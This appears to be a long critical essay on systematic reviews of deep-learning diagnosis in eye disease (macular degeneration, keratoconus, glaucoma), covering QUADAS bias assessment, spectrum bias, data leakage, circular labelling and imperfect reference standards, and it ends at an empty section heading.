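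Zhu, Niu and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on similar evidence in a newer review, *Performance of Deep Learning in Classifying Age-Related Macular Degeneration From Images*. They searched the literature up to April 2026 and included 28 studies. In the 16 that distinguished wet from dry AMD, pooled sensitivity and specificity were both 95%. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate, lowering it one level for risk of bias but not for inconsistency, although they describe the variation between studies as extreme and warn that the averages may not transfer to other clinics.

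The review's prediction intervals may make the results look more consistent than they were. For sensitivity in telling wet from dry AMD, the confidence interval is 91% to 97% and the prediction interval is 89% to 97%. With 22 datasets, the two intervals can be this close only if chance explains nearly all the differences between datasets, but the reviewers report high heterogeneity. If chance explained very little of the variation, the same confidence interval would imply a prediction interval from about 50% to almost 100%. The correct prediction interval is probably between these extremes, and the published one is implausibly narrow.

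Zhu and colleagues also conclude that AI is more sensitive than senior ophthalmologists at detecting AMD of any kind, with 98% against 75%. They call this head-to-head evidence, but the 98% is an average over 27 studies and the 75% comes from only three of them, so the two figures mostly describe different images. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (Luo and Wang, 2026) used only paired results, in which AI and human graders read images from the same patients. It found that AI had slightly lower sensitivity than the graders but higher specificity. That review covered fundus photographs and referable AMD, which usually means intermediate or advanced disease, so the tasks differ too. Still, the paired comparison is the better method, and it does not support the claim that AI is more sensitive.

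### The earlier meta-analysis

Leng and colleagues' 2023 review shows how much these judgements depend on the reviewers. They reported an average sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 97%, close to Cochrane's averages, but were far more confident in their results. They concluded that neural networks are "effective in detecting age-related macular degeneration with high diagnostic accuracy".

The confidence intervals were 94% to 94% for sensitivity and 97% to 97% for specificity, with an I² above 99% for both. Like those in the 2021 review, these intervals are narrower than a random-effects calculation should give. For 56 models to produce an interval this narrow, nearly all their true sensitivities would have to lie within about four percentage points of 94%, but the sensitivities in the review run from 6% to 100%. The 6% comes from a network that sorted fundus photographs into eight classes.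 Its specificity was 94%, so it flagged 6% of eyes with AMD and 6% of eyes without it, which is no better than chance.

Leng and colleagues also seem to have read their tests for the causes of heterogeneity backwards. They name the type of AMD and the number of network layers as the causes, but the P values for these were 0.19 and 0.49, which are no evidence of an effect. They say that accuracy was not linked to network design or image type, but the P values for these were 0.0004 and 0.0002. They set aside the more useful result, that sensitivity was 94% with OCT scans and 83% with fundus photographs. Zhu and colleagues later found a similar gap for telling wet from dry AMD, with sensitivities of 97% and 89%.

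Leng and colleagues differ most from the Cochrane review on risk of bias. They used QUADAS-2 and judged patient selection to be at low risk in 16 of their 18 studies and at unclear risk in the other two. But they list among their limitations that eight studies included no retinal disease other than AMD and that some left out poor-quality images or patients with a second eye disease. Kang and colleagues gave high-risk ratings for these kinds of problems.

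### QUADAS-2 applied to a typical study

A hypothetical study with features common in this literature shows how two teams can use the same tool and disagree. A hospital team takes 600 OCT scans from its archive, 180 from patients with wet AMD and the rest from patients with dry AMD and healthy volunteers. It discards blurred scans, and two retinal specialists label the rest. The team then trains four networks, compares the networks on 120 scans it had set aside, and publishes the results of the best one.

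| Domain | What reviewers ask | This study | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Were patients consecutive or random? Did the team avoid a case–control design and inappropriate exclusions? | It chose scans by diagnosis and dropped blurred ones | High |
| Index test | Did the test run without knowledge of the reference standard? Did the team fix the threshold in advance? | The team used the correct answers to choose the network | High, on a strict reading |
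| Reference standard | Is it likely to be correct? Did the graders work without knowing the test's result? | Graders worked first, but saw only the OCT scan | Unclear |
| Flow and timing | Was the interval short? Did everyone get the same reference standard and enter the analysis? | Both readings used the same scan, but discarded scans are missing | Low or high |

One unfavorable answer can be enough for a rating of high risk of bias. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* compares human raters with four AI chatbots. In one example, the human raters accepted a study's exclusions but were unsure whether its sample was consecutive, and the study used a case–control design. They rated patient selection as high risk, as did all four chatbots.

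The index test domain is the hardest to apply to AI. Reviewers must judge whether the test was interpreted without knowledge of the reference standard, which makes most sense for a human reader who might have seen the diagnosis. Software doesn't have access to the labels when it analyzes a test scan, so a reviewer who takes the question literally will answer yes and rate the risk of bias as low. Leng and colleagues rated the index test as low risk in all 18 of their studies. But the imaginary team knew the labels when it chose among four networks, and this inflates accuracy in much the same way as choosing the threshold on the test images. None of the standard questions covers whether scans from one patient appear in both the training and test sets. Kang and colleagues used a version of QUADAS-2 with revised questions.

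The discarded scans could count against the study in the patient selection domain if the team dropped them before the test, or in the flow and timing domain if it dropped them because the network could not read them. Papers often do not report which happened.

The healthy volunteers also make the study a poor fit for Cochrane's question, which was about people with AMD.

### What QUADAS-3 changes

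Under the 2026 revision, *Quadas-3*, reviewers have more to do before they judge any study. They first state the question that each meta-analysis should answer, then describe the ideal accuracy trial for that question. For wet AMD, such a trial might recruit consecutive patients with untreated AMD at ordinary eye clinics and run a finished algorithm at a threshold fixed beforehand. Retinal specialists would use OCT and angiography to diagnose every patient, and patients with ungradable images would stay in the analysis. Reviewers who describe the ideal trial first will find it harder to lower their standards once they see how weak the available studies are.

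Reviewers define the question and the ideal trial once per review, according to the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool. For each study, they then draw a flow diagram and list the accuracy estimates they want to assess. They judge bias and applicability separately for each estimate, whereas QUADAS-2 used one set of ratings for the whole study.

Rating each estimate separately matters a great deal for AI, because one paper often contains several estimates of very different quality. Google's 2016 study, for example, reported results both with ungradable images excluded and with them counted as referable, and a single rating cannot describe both analyses. A paper with an internal and an external test can now receive a poor rating for one and a better rating for the other.

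The four domains in QUADAS-3 are now participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers would naturally consider missing images under analysis. According to the developers' 2025 conference abstract, reviewers can also answer "probably yes" or "probably no", and "no information" replaces "unclear". "Unclear" could mean either that a paper left something out or that the reviewers could not decide how to interpret it.

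Finally, reviewers judge each estimate's overall risk of bias, which QUADAS-2 did not formally require. They can then repeat a meta-analysis without the estimates at high risk. In Cochrane's AMD review, all the external results were at high risk, so excluding them would have left no external results to analyse.

*Piloting QUADAS-3*, by Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, describes how the developers tested drafts of the tool. Sixteen people tried it at a conference workshop, seven researchers talked through their reasoning while using it, and seven review authors applied it in five real reviews. Most liked it, though they asked for worked examples. This is evidence that reviewers find the tool usable, but not that two teams would reach the same judgements with it. The disagreement over AMD studies suggests that consistent judgements are harder to achieve than usability.

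*Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, published in October 2026, is one of the first reviews to use the tool. It covers a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer. The reviewers judged 28 estimates and rated 20 at high risk of bias for participants and 11 for analysis. The main problems included selected patient groups and thresholds chosen after the fact, both of which are familiar from studies of AI in eye disease.

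### QUADAS-AI is still unfinished

QUADAS-3 covers diagnostic tests of every kind. A separate project, QUADAS-AI, is meant to add questions specific to AI. Guni and colleagues set out the plan in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024). An international panel, probably of more than 150 people, would rate candidate questions over several rounds. Questions that at least 75% of the panel rated important or very important would go to a final meeting. The team planned to use the structure of QUADAS-3 if a draft was ready in time, and expected to finish by the end of 2024.

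QUADAS-AI was still unfinished long after that date. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability*, a review from July 2026, lists it as still in development. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a September 2026 review of AI for fungal skin infections, notes that no consensus version was available when its literature search closed.

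Both 2026 AMD reviews used AI-adapted versions of PROBAST, a tool for judging studies of prediction models. It covers some of what QUADAS-2 leaves out. Luo and Wang looked for test sets that were too small, overlap between training and test data, and analyses that treated a patient's two eyes as independent. Their concerns were most often about the analysis domain. Zhu and colleagues, using a newer version, judged only seven of 28 studies to be at high risk of bias in the testing phase, although 26 were retrospective.

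Some reviewers already report using QUADAS-AI. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection*, a January 2026 review of AI for finding fatty deposits in the neck arteries, describes it as a consensus-based tool and applies it in the four domains of QUADAS-2. The consensus process had not produced a final version by then, so these reviewers must have used an earlier proposal or their own adaptation. Two reviews that name QUADAS-AI may therefore have used different questions, and readers need to check the supplementary tables to see which questions each one used.

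## Reviews of AI for keratoconus: clear cases and doubtful cases

Cochrane's AMD reviewers marked studies down for how they chose their patients, and nearly all keratoconus studies have the same fault. Corneal specialists easily recognise advanced keratoconus but disagree about early cases, so a system's measured accuracy depends heavily on which kind of patient the researchers recruit.

### Why early keratoconus matters

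Keratoconus usually starts after puberty and progresses over two or three decades. *Machine Learning Algorithms to Detect Subclinical Keratoconus* (Maile et al., 2021) gives frequency estimates ranging from 1 in 375 people in Northern Europe to 1 in 48 in some ethnic groups. Glasses correct the blur at first, then patients need contact lenses, and surgeons eventually offer about a fifth of patients a corneal transplant. Cross-linking, a treatment with riboflavin and ultraviolet light, can stop the disease from progressing, so it helps most when given early.

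Early detection also matters before laser eye surgery. In LASIK, the best-known operation, a surgeon reshapes the cornea by removing tissue. If the cornea has undetected keratoconus, it may then weaken and bulge. *Machine learning helps improve diagnostic ability of subclinical keratoconus* describes this as the most severe complication of LASIK, and as irreversible. It is rare, and Larkin (2020), in *AI for keratoconus diagnosis*, gives a rate of at least 10 in 30,000. Screening is most needed for candidates whose eyes still see well with glasses and look normal under a microscope.

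Doctors depend on corneal imaging for these eyes. Topography maps the curvature of the front surface, often from the reflection of concentric rings. Tomography also measures the back surface and the thickness, using cross-sectional images from OCT or from a camera such as the one in the widely used Pentacam scanner. Software converts the measurements into colour maps and into numbers, such as the steepest curvature and the thickness at the thinnest point. AI systems use either the maps or the numbers as input. The back surface is especially informative. In one study that Maile and colleagues reviewed, adding its curvature raised an algorithm's sensitivity for early disease from 75% to 92%.

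Manifest keratoconus shows signs in a clinical examination, but subclinical keratoconus does not, and researchers have no agreed definition of it. They most often mean an eye with suspicious topography in a person whose other eye has keratoconus. An eye with "forme fruste" keratoconus has normal topography too, and is suspect only because the other eye has the disease. Eyes with suspicious topography are easier for an AI system to detect, so the difficulty of the task may differ greatly between two studies of "early keratoconus".

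### The Cochrane review of 2023

Cochrane's *How accurate is artificial intelligence for diagnosing keratoconus?*, by Vandevenne, Favuzza and colleagues, covers 63 studies published between 1994 and 2022. The last two rows of the table apply the pooled figures to 1,000 people at the prevalence the reviewers assumed.

| | Manifest keratoconus | Subclinical keratoconus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 54 | 28 |
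| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 98.6% (97.6–99.1) | 90.0% (84.5–93.8) |
| Specificity (95% CI) | 98.3% (97.4–98.9) | 95.5% (91.9–97.5) |
| Certainty of evidence | Low | Very low for sensitivity, low for specificity |
| Assumed prevalence | 3% | 1% |
| Missed cases | 0 | 1 |
| False positives | 17 | 45 |

The plain-language summary reports 49 false positives for subclinical disease, but a specificity of 95.5% among 990 healthy people gives about 45. Only about one in six people flagged would have the disease. Most false positives lead to further non-invasive tests. A missed case is more serious, because that person may then have surgery.

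For this reason the reviewers suggested that future systems should favour sensitivity over specificity, but their own method of selecting results gave the two equal weight. When a paper tested several algorithms, they took the one with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. By that measure, an algorithm with 85% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores higher than one with 95% and 88%, although a surgeon would probably prefer the second. Taking the best of several results also inflates the average, as it did in the 2019 review of AI and clinicians.

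Tiong, Liu and Ting (2024), in a commentary on the review for the journal Eye, report that none of the 63 studies had a low risk of bias and low concern about applicability in every QUADAS-2 domain. Only one had external validation. The reviewers had required at least two cornea specialists to interpret the images for the reference standard, but in 30 studies it was unclear how the researchers had set that standard. Fifty-eight studies used a two-gate design.

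The review found no difference in accuracy between study designs, but it had little chance of detecting one because one side of the comparison had at most five studies.

### Reviews since then

*Deep Learning Models Used in the Diagnostic Workup of Keratoconus* (Bodmer, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies, all of deep learning. Only 12 gave enough data for a 2x2 table, and the reviewers pooled ten of these in what they call an exploratory meta-analysis. For systems that read topography or Pentacam maps, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity was 97.2% (interval 85.7% to 99.5%). Results with OCT were similar.

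One of the pooled studies shows why the interval is so wide. Chen and colleagues tested their system on 532 eyes from a separate dataset, and it flagged 498 of the 500 with keratoconus. It also flagged 12 of the 32 healthy eyes, a specificity of 62.5%. The overall accuracy was still 97.4% because 94% of the eyes had keratoconus, so a program that labelled every eye diseased would have been 94% accurate.

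Bodmer and colleagues write in their discussion that only nine of the 19 studies reported how the images were labelled, but in their results they describe the labelling as unclear in nine, which would leave ten that reported it. By either count, readers of about half the studies cannot judge the diagnoses used to test the system. The reviewers considered the reference standard appropriate in only four studies, meaning that two corneal specialists had independently classified each image.

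*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Diagnostic Modality for Keratoconus* (Bulbanat, Buabbas and colleagues, 2025) has a larger problem. It pooled 19 studies, found a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 97.6%, and concluded that AI is reliable for early diagnosis. But it excluded eight studies because they compared normal eyes with early keratoconus, so its averages provide little evidence of how well AI detects early disease.

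The statistics are also weak. Ten of the studies gave no standard errors, so the reviewers estimated them from the other nine, although a standard error for sensitivity can be calculated from the sensitivity and the number of diseased eyes. The reported standard deviation between studies is 7 percentage points, which implies a prediction interval for sensitivity of about 79% to 100%.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Laser-Assisted Refractive Surgery*, a review from October 2026, is even more enthusiastic, calling AI "exceptionally well suited" to screening before surgery. It reports that systems combining the cornea's shape with its mechanical response routinely exceed 90% for both sensitivity and specificity. One such system, the Tomographic and Biomechanical Index, combines Pentacam measurements with the cornea's response to a puff of air. Its developers reported 90% sensitivity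 and 96% specificity for subclinical disease, but Maile and colleagues report that sensitivity was 63% and specificity 83% when another team applied the same thresholds to new patients. Tiong and colleagues give 84% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a revised version.

### How two gates keep out the difficult cases

In a typical two-gate study of keratoconus, the patients come from a corneal clinic and already have the diagnosis, while the healthy people are often candidates surgeons have found fit for laser surgery. Such a study leaves out people whose corneas puzzled their doctors, because they have been neither firmly diagnosed nor declared healthy.

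Two of the studies that Bodmer and colleagues pooled selected clear cases and reported high accuracy. In a Japanese study by Kamiya and colleagues, patients needed evident changes on topography and at least one sign under the microscope. Controls needed normal topography and no more than moderate refractive errors, and the team excluded other corneal diseases. Sensitivity was 98.4% and specificity was 100%. Zéboulon and colleagues, in France, searched for examinations with classic patterns until they had enough for each group. Their system made no errors on 200 test eyes.

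Such samples produce spectrum bias, an error in measured accuracy that arises because the mix of cases differs from the mix in practice. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* attributes it to starting with people whose disease status is already known. Overall sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities for plain and doubtful cases, weighted by *w*, the share of diseased people whose disease is plain:

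$$Se = w \times Se_{\text{plain}} + (1-w) \times Se_{\text{doubtful}}$$

A study that recruits only plain cases sets *w* to 1. Specificity works the same way among healthy people.

The two sensitivities can differ greatly. Kuo, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Keratoconus Screening Based on Deep Learning Approach of Corneal Topography*, trained a network on manifest keratoconus and normal eyes. In the test set, it detected 33 of 36 manifest cases (92%) and correctly classified 34 of 36 normal eyes as normal (94%). It detected only eight of 28 subclinical cases (29%). With so few eyes, the confidence interval is wide, from about 13% to 49%, but even its upper end is far below 92%. In the abstract, the team wrote only that the model "positively predicted" subclinical keratoconus, without giving the figure.

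The network was not trained on subclinical eyes, so this result does not rule out that deep learning can find them. A Chinese team that included such eyes in training detected 76.5% of them, according to Maile and colleagues.

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people with a system that is about as accurate on diseased eyes as Kuo's network. The number of people in each group and the system's accuracy on healthy eyes that look unusual are invented.

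| Group | People | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest keratoconus | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Subclinical keratoconus | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Healthy, ordinary cornea | 8,700 | 8,265 (95%) |
| Healthy, unusual-looking cornea | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

A two-gate study would use the first and third rows and report 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. From these, the clinic would expect to miss 30 of its 300 cases and raise 485 false alarms. In fact it misses 150 and raises 735, so sensitivity is 50% and specificity 92%, although neither the system nor its threshold has changed. A lower threshold would not solve the problem if subclinical eyes and unusual healthy eyes have similar scores.

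Maile and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, all of which included subclinical eyes. Of these, 21 reported accuracy for separating just two groups, usually subclinical and normal eyes, although clinic patients also include people with manifest disease and people who have already had eye surgery. When one team added those groups, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 88.8%. Maile and colleagues rated 19 of the 26 studies at high risk of bias for patient selection.

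They also found five papers that tested a published model on new eyes. In three, sensitivity was more than 20 percentage points lower than in the original study. One model kept its accuracy, and the result for the fifth depended on who had made the diagnoses. Differences between the patient groups and overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data, could both explain the lower sensitivity.

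### Both eyes of one person

Leakage, which occurs when information from the test set reaches the system during training, can also inflate estimates of accuracy. A person's two corneas resemble each other, and keratoconus usually affects both. If the left eye is in the training set and the right eye in the test set, the system may do well by recognising features peculiar to that person, which won't help it with a new patient.

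Leakage arises easily when researchers split eyes or images at random instead of splitting patients. In 2020, Abdelmotaal and colleagues split 3,218 eyes from 1,669 patients into 2,574 for training and 644 for testing. If they assigned eyes at random, about 500 of the 644 test eyes came from patients whose other eye was in the training set. The risk is greater when each eye has many images. Elsawy and colleagues had 26,736 OCT images of 413 eyes, or about 65 per eye, so a random split of images would put nearly every eye in both sets.

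Bodmer and colleagues list these numbers but do not record whether each team kept patients separate. Kuo and colleagues describe how they divided 354 images from 206 patients and mention using one image per patient only for the subclinical set.

Neither Bodmer's nor Maile's team estimates how much leakage inflates accuracy. The effect may be small in a large dataset, such as the one in the Singapore study of diabetic retinopathy, but many keratoconus studies have only a few hundred images. Assigning all of a patient's images to either the training set or the test set prevents leakage, as does using one eye per patient, which Feng and colleagues did with 854 people.

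### Labels made from the algorithm's own inputs

Some researchers label eyes using the same measurements that the algorithm takes as input. The Pentacam's software calculates an index called BAD-D, which summarises how far a cornea departs from normal values. Chen and colleagues accepted a control eye only if its BAD-D was below 1.6, then tested whether a network could tell eyes with keratoconus from healthy ones using Pentacam maps. A network could do well by learning to reproduce the index. If BAD-D misses an early case, the label is wrong, and a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

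If a scanner's screening index alone decided every label, a program that read off the index would score 100%. Lavric and colleagues came close to labelling cases this way. They compared 25 methods on measurements from a Japanese OCT scanner and took the severity of disease from that scanner's own screening index. The best method's sensitivity of 89.5% therefore measures agreement with the index, which may not agree with a doctor's diagnosis.

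External validation does not necessarily remove the problem. Tiong and colleagues credit only one study with it, in which Al-Timemy and colleagues tested a system on 150 eyes from a hospital in São Paulo. Three specialists voted on the labels, but the criteria for suspected keratoconus included a BAD-D between 1.6 and 3.0. The system read maps from the Pentacam, which also produces that index. If the index and the algorithm make the same error, testing on new patients cannot reveal it.

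Kuo and colleagues labelled subclinical eyes mainly by the pattern on the topographic map, and gave their network the same kind of map. They cite the correlation between the network's output and topographic indices as evidence that the network is reliable. Correlation with measurements from other devices would have been more persuasive, but they found none with BAD-D or with an index of the cornea's mechanical response.

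Newer methods have the same problem. *Data-Driven Detection of Subclinical Keratoconus via Semi-Supervised Clustering of Multidimensional Corneal Biomarkers* (Kandakji, Balal and colleagues, 2025) used 25,816 scans from 5,005 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital and identified subclinical eyes by grouping scans according to age and 20 indices from one OCT device. This avoids disagreement between experts, but testing an algorithm for that device against these labels will again measure agreement with the device.

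Independent labels have weaknesses too. Many researchers call an eye subclinical because the person's other eye has keratoconus. The algorithm is not given data from the other eye, so the label is not circular, but nobody has shown that all such eyes go on to develop the disease. Experts also disagree. When hospitals in Antwerp and Paris classified the same eyes, one algorithm's sensitivity for subclinical keratoconus was 61% by Antwerp's labels and 100% by Paris's, though there were only about 20 subclinical cases.

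### What two-gate studies can establish

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, defend the design as a starting point, because restricting the range of patients can help in the early investigation of a test. The practical case for it is strong when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 375, researchers would need to examine about 37,500 people to find 100 with keratoconus, whereas a corneal clinic can supply 100 from its records. If a system fails on clear cases, its developers can abandon it before spending much on it.

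Success is less informative. It shows that the images contain enough information to separate obvious disease from obvious health, which doctors can usually do already, but not how many doubtful cases a clinic would miss. Rutjes and colleagues say that, for an overall evaluation, a two-gate study should closely mimic one that recruits from a single clinical population. Researchers can get closer to this by deliberately recruiting doubtful eyes and reporting their results separately, as Kuo and colleagues did.

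Two-gate studies also become harder to defend as a first step as more of them accumulate. The studies in the Cochrane review span 28 years, and almost all use a two-gate design. Optometry Times (2026) describes a new system for detecting keratoconus whose developers still list subclinical cases and external validation as future priorities.

A decisive study of which apparently normal corneas are unsafe for surgery would follow consecutive LASIK patients, but at Larkin's figure, 30,000 cases would yield only about ten with this complication. Starting with eyes whose outcome is already known is more practical. Lopes and colleagues trained a system on 71 eyes that had developed the complication and 298 that had remained stable after LASIK. This is still a two-gate design, but the labels for these eyes came from the outcome of surgery, not from a scanner index or an expert's judgement. On separate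 data, the system detected 85% of 188 subclinical eyes. Those eyes were labelled subclinical because the other eye had keratoconus, so the result does not show how many of them surgery would have harmed.

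## Reviews of AI for glaucoma: a disease without an agreed reference standard

Keratoconus specialists disagree mostly about early cases, while glaucoma specialists also disagree about which findings define the disease. *Applications of deep learning in detection of glaucoma*, by Mirzania, Thompson and Muir, lists the lack of a true reference standard among the challenges for AI.

### Four ways to define glaucoma

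The optic nerve leaves the eye at the optic disc, which has a pale hollow in its centre called the cup. As glaucoma kills nerve fibres, the cup grows and the rim around it thins. Doctors look for these signs in photographs, but some healthy people have large cups from birth.

In a visual field test, dim lights appear one at a time, the patient presses a button on noticing one, and the machine maps the areas of lost vision. Results vary with attention and practice, so doctors usually repeat the test before accepting a defect as real. OCT measures the thickness of the nerve fibre layer and compares it with a database of healthy eyes, so an unusual but healthy eye can look diseased. Doctors can also wait to see whether the disc, the visual field or the nerve fibre layer gets worse, but this can take years.

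These definitions identify different people. According to earlier work cited in *Performance of OCT-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Detecting and Predicting Glaucoma Progression* (Alzahrani, Alhithlool and colleagues, 2026), the first detectable change in large trials was structural in 35% to 55% of eyes and a loss of function in 35% to 86%, depending on the patients and the criteria. *Artificial intelligence in glaucoma* notes that specialists also do not agree on how much change counts as progression.

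### How the definition changes the result

*Artificial intelligence-based glaucoma screening in primary care* (Lima-Cabrita, Wehbi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 671 people aged 55 to 65 who were screened in Lisbon. An AI system called MONA-GLC scored their photographs, using a threshold fixed in advance. Six glaucoma specialists, chosen because they agreed well on the size of the optic cup, graded the same photographs in pairs. The pairs still disagreed about whether to refer 203 of the 671 people (30%). After a third specialist settled these cases, the panel referred 118 people. It would have referred 234 if one specialist's vote had been enough.

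Referred patients had a visual field test, and two specialists then made the diagnosis. The strict definition of glaucoma required both a damaged disc and a typical field defect, while the lenient one required only a typical field defect, or disc damage with certain supporting signs. The team counted 40 people as having glaucoma, but only 18 of them met the strict definition. Another 24 had some of the signs without meeting either definition. The same examinations could therefore yield 18, 40 or 64 cases.

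The AI system found 31 of the 40 cases, a sensitivity of 78% (interval 62% to 89%), and had a specificity of 95%. The specialist panel found 30, one fewer than the AI, and referred 52 more people. Both sensitivities are probably too high, because only 117 people had a field test and the team assumed that the 512 people nobody had flagged did not have glaucoma. If 2% of those 512 had the disease, the AI system would have found 31 of 50 cases, or 62%. This error, called verification bias, arises when researchers apply the full reference standard mainly to people with a positive result.

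Doubtful cases can change specificity even more. In *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI*, a specialist examined 213 people and found definite glaucoma in 129, suspicious discs in 33 and neither in 51. The AI system, which ran on a smartphone camera, had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 94% when suspicious discs counted as disease. It flagged 148 people in the first two groups, so at least 19 of them had only suspicious discs. If only definite glaucoma counts as disease, the flagged people with suspicious discs become false positives. Specificity then falls to between 57% and 74%, and sensitivity is between 89% and 100%, depending on how many of the 148 had only suspicious discs.

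Accuracy also depends on the stage of disease. More than half of the definite cases in the smartphone study were advanced, whereas three quarters of the Lisbon cases were mild. The AI system in Lisbon missed nine people with glaucoma, and all their affected eyes had early disease. *Combined diagnostic accuracy of two artificial intelligence systems for glaucoma diagnosis*, a study from two Brazilian referral clinics, also found much lower sensitivity in eyes with a thicker nerve fibre layer, which usually means earlier disease.

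### When the graders are wrong

Grading errors make a perfect test look less accurate than it is, and they can make a worse system look better than a perfect one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people at a clinic have glaucoma, and graders misclassify 10% of the people with the disease and 10% of those without it. They label 260 people as having glaucoma, 180 of them correctly, and 740 as healthy, 720 of them correctly.

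| System | True sensitivity and specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 69% | 97% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the graders' | 90%, 90% | 65% | 88% |
| Copies the graders exactly | 90%, 90% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect system's measured sensitivity is 180/260. The system that copies the graders misses 20 people with glaucoma and raises 80 false alarms, but none of these errors appear in the study's results. Real systems probably fall between the last two rows, because developers usually train them on labels from similar graders.

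If the system's errors are independent of the graders', measured sensitivity is

$$Se_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\pi\, Se_R\, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)(1-Sp)}{\pi\, Se_R + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}$$

where π is the prevalence, *Se* and *Sp* are the system's true sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ are those of the graders. The second term in the numerator counts healthy people whom the graders and the system both get wrong.

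An error rate of 10% is plausible for glaucoma. Two graders who each made independent errors in 10% of cases would disagree about 18% of people. The Lisbon specialists' 30% disagreement would correspond to an error rate of about 18%, although they were deciding whether to refer people, so some of their disagreement may reflect different levels of caution.

Panels reduce the problem if their members make different mistakes. With three independent graders, each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the perfect system's measured sensitivity rises from 69% to 90%. Voting does not help if all three mistake the same naturally large cups for glaucoma. Statisticians can also use latent class models, which treat the true diagnosis as unknown and estimate accuracy from several imperfect tests on the same people. The simplest ones assume that the tests' errors are independent,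 which is doubtful when two of the tests use the same photograph.

### The 2026 review that did not pool

Alzahrani and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, published from 2018 to 2024, of AI that uses OCT to detect or predict glaucoma progression. The studies covered more than 14,000 eyes. Twelve had only internal validation. The reviewers decided against a meta-analysis because the models, the reference standards for progression and the reported outcomes differed too much. Six of the studies, led by Lee, Mariottoni, Hou, Nouri-Mahdavi, Bowd and Mandal, illustrate these differences.

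| Study | Eyes | Task | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 45 | Predict progression in short-sighted young adults | 84% | 85% |
| Mariottoni | 816 | Detect structural change between two scans | 87% | 86% |
| Hou | 4,211 | Predict field worsening, as labelled by an algorithm | 100% | 93% |
| Nouri-Mahdavi | 104 | Predict field worsening in moderate to advanced disease | 66% | 85% |
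| Bowd | 237 | Detect change after 12 months | 50% | 70% |
| Mandal | 3,253 | Tell progression from normal ageing | 50% ("hit ratio") | 95% |

The reviewers reported ranges and simple averages instead. Sensitivity ranged from 66% to 100% (mean 83.6%), specificity from 82% to 95% (mean 88.7%), and AUC from 0.74 to 0.97 (mean 0.86). These figures exclude Bowd's 12-month results and Mandal's hit ratio, which the reviewers were unsure they could treat as a sensitivity. Including both would lower mean sensitivity to about 75%.

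Alzahrani and colleagues also conclude that AI did better than conventional methods, citing an accuracy of 91.4% against 82.8% in Bowd's study. But accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. The review gives these as 50% and 70% at 12 months, and 76% and 83% at 24 months, and neither pair is compatible with 91.4%. In the table that compares AI with "clinicians", the only comparison figures are for a conventional OCT measurement, not for clinicians.

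The claim that AI detected progression up to nine months early comes from one study of 86 eyes. The study's system predicted the result of a 12-month follow-up, partly from artificially generated OCT images, with an AUC of 0.81. A correct prediction could be useful, but it differs from detecting existing damage that doctors have missed.

Using QUADAS-2, the reviewers rated ten of the 13 studies at high risk of bias for the index test, which is hard to reconcile with their description of overall rigour as "high". They rated the risk for patient selection as unclear in nine studies, high in two and low in two, and the risk for flow and timing as high in four, unclear in three and low in six. They rated the risk for the reference standard as low in ten studies, although they warn that several studies used labels produced by an algorithm.

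### The 2025 meta-analysis that did

*Deep Learning in Glaucoma Detection and Progression Prediction* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 63 datasets from 48 studies with a bivariate model, analysing photographs and OCT separately.

| Detecting glaucoma | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, all | 92% (89–94) | 93% (90–95) |
| Photographs, internal validation | 93% (91–95) | 95% (93–97) |
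| Photographs, external validation | 86% (82–93) | 88% (80–93) |
| OCT, all | 90% (84–94) | 87% (81–91) |
| OCT, internal validation | 93% (85–96) | 89% (83–93) |
| OCT, external validation | 83% (73–90) | 80% (68–88) |

The reviewers took the best result for each dataset and treated datasets from the same study as independent. They included six external datasets for one Chinese system, with sensitivities from 82% to 96% and specificities from 71% to 97%. They acknowledged considerable heterogeneity and showed it in forest plots, but did not report I² or τ² beside the averages. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals for the 42 photograph datasets gives prediction intervals of about 55% to 99% for sensitivity and 50% to 99% for specificity.

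The pooled AUC of 0.90 for photographs is inconsistent with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 93%, which together imply an AUC of at least 0.925. Ling and colleagues give the AUC as 0.96 in their discussion.

Ling's team also pooled four studies of progression on OCT and found a sensitivity of 74% (interval 51% to 89%) and a specificity of 93%. Three of the four used data from Duke University, so they may share patients. One of those three is Mandal's, and the team pooled its hit ratio of 50% as a sensitivity. They also list an AUC of 0.50 for that study, which is no better than chance, although a sensitivity of 50% at a specificity of 95% normally implies an AUC above 0.7. The 0.50 may be the sensitivity copied into the wrong column.

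Neither review tests whether accuracy depends on how the studies defined glaucoma. Ling and colleagues recorded each study's reference standard, but compared results only by image type and validation. They rated more than 80% of studies at low risk of bias for the reference standard, partly because glaucoma specialists had made the diagnoses. The disagreement in Lisbon suggests that relying on specialist diagnosis is a lenient way to judge risk of bias.

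### The case for and against pooling

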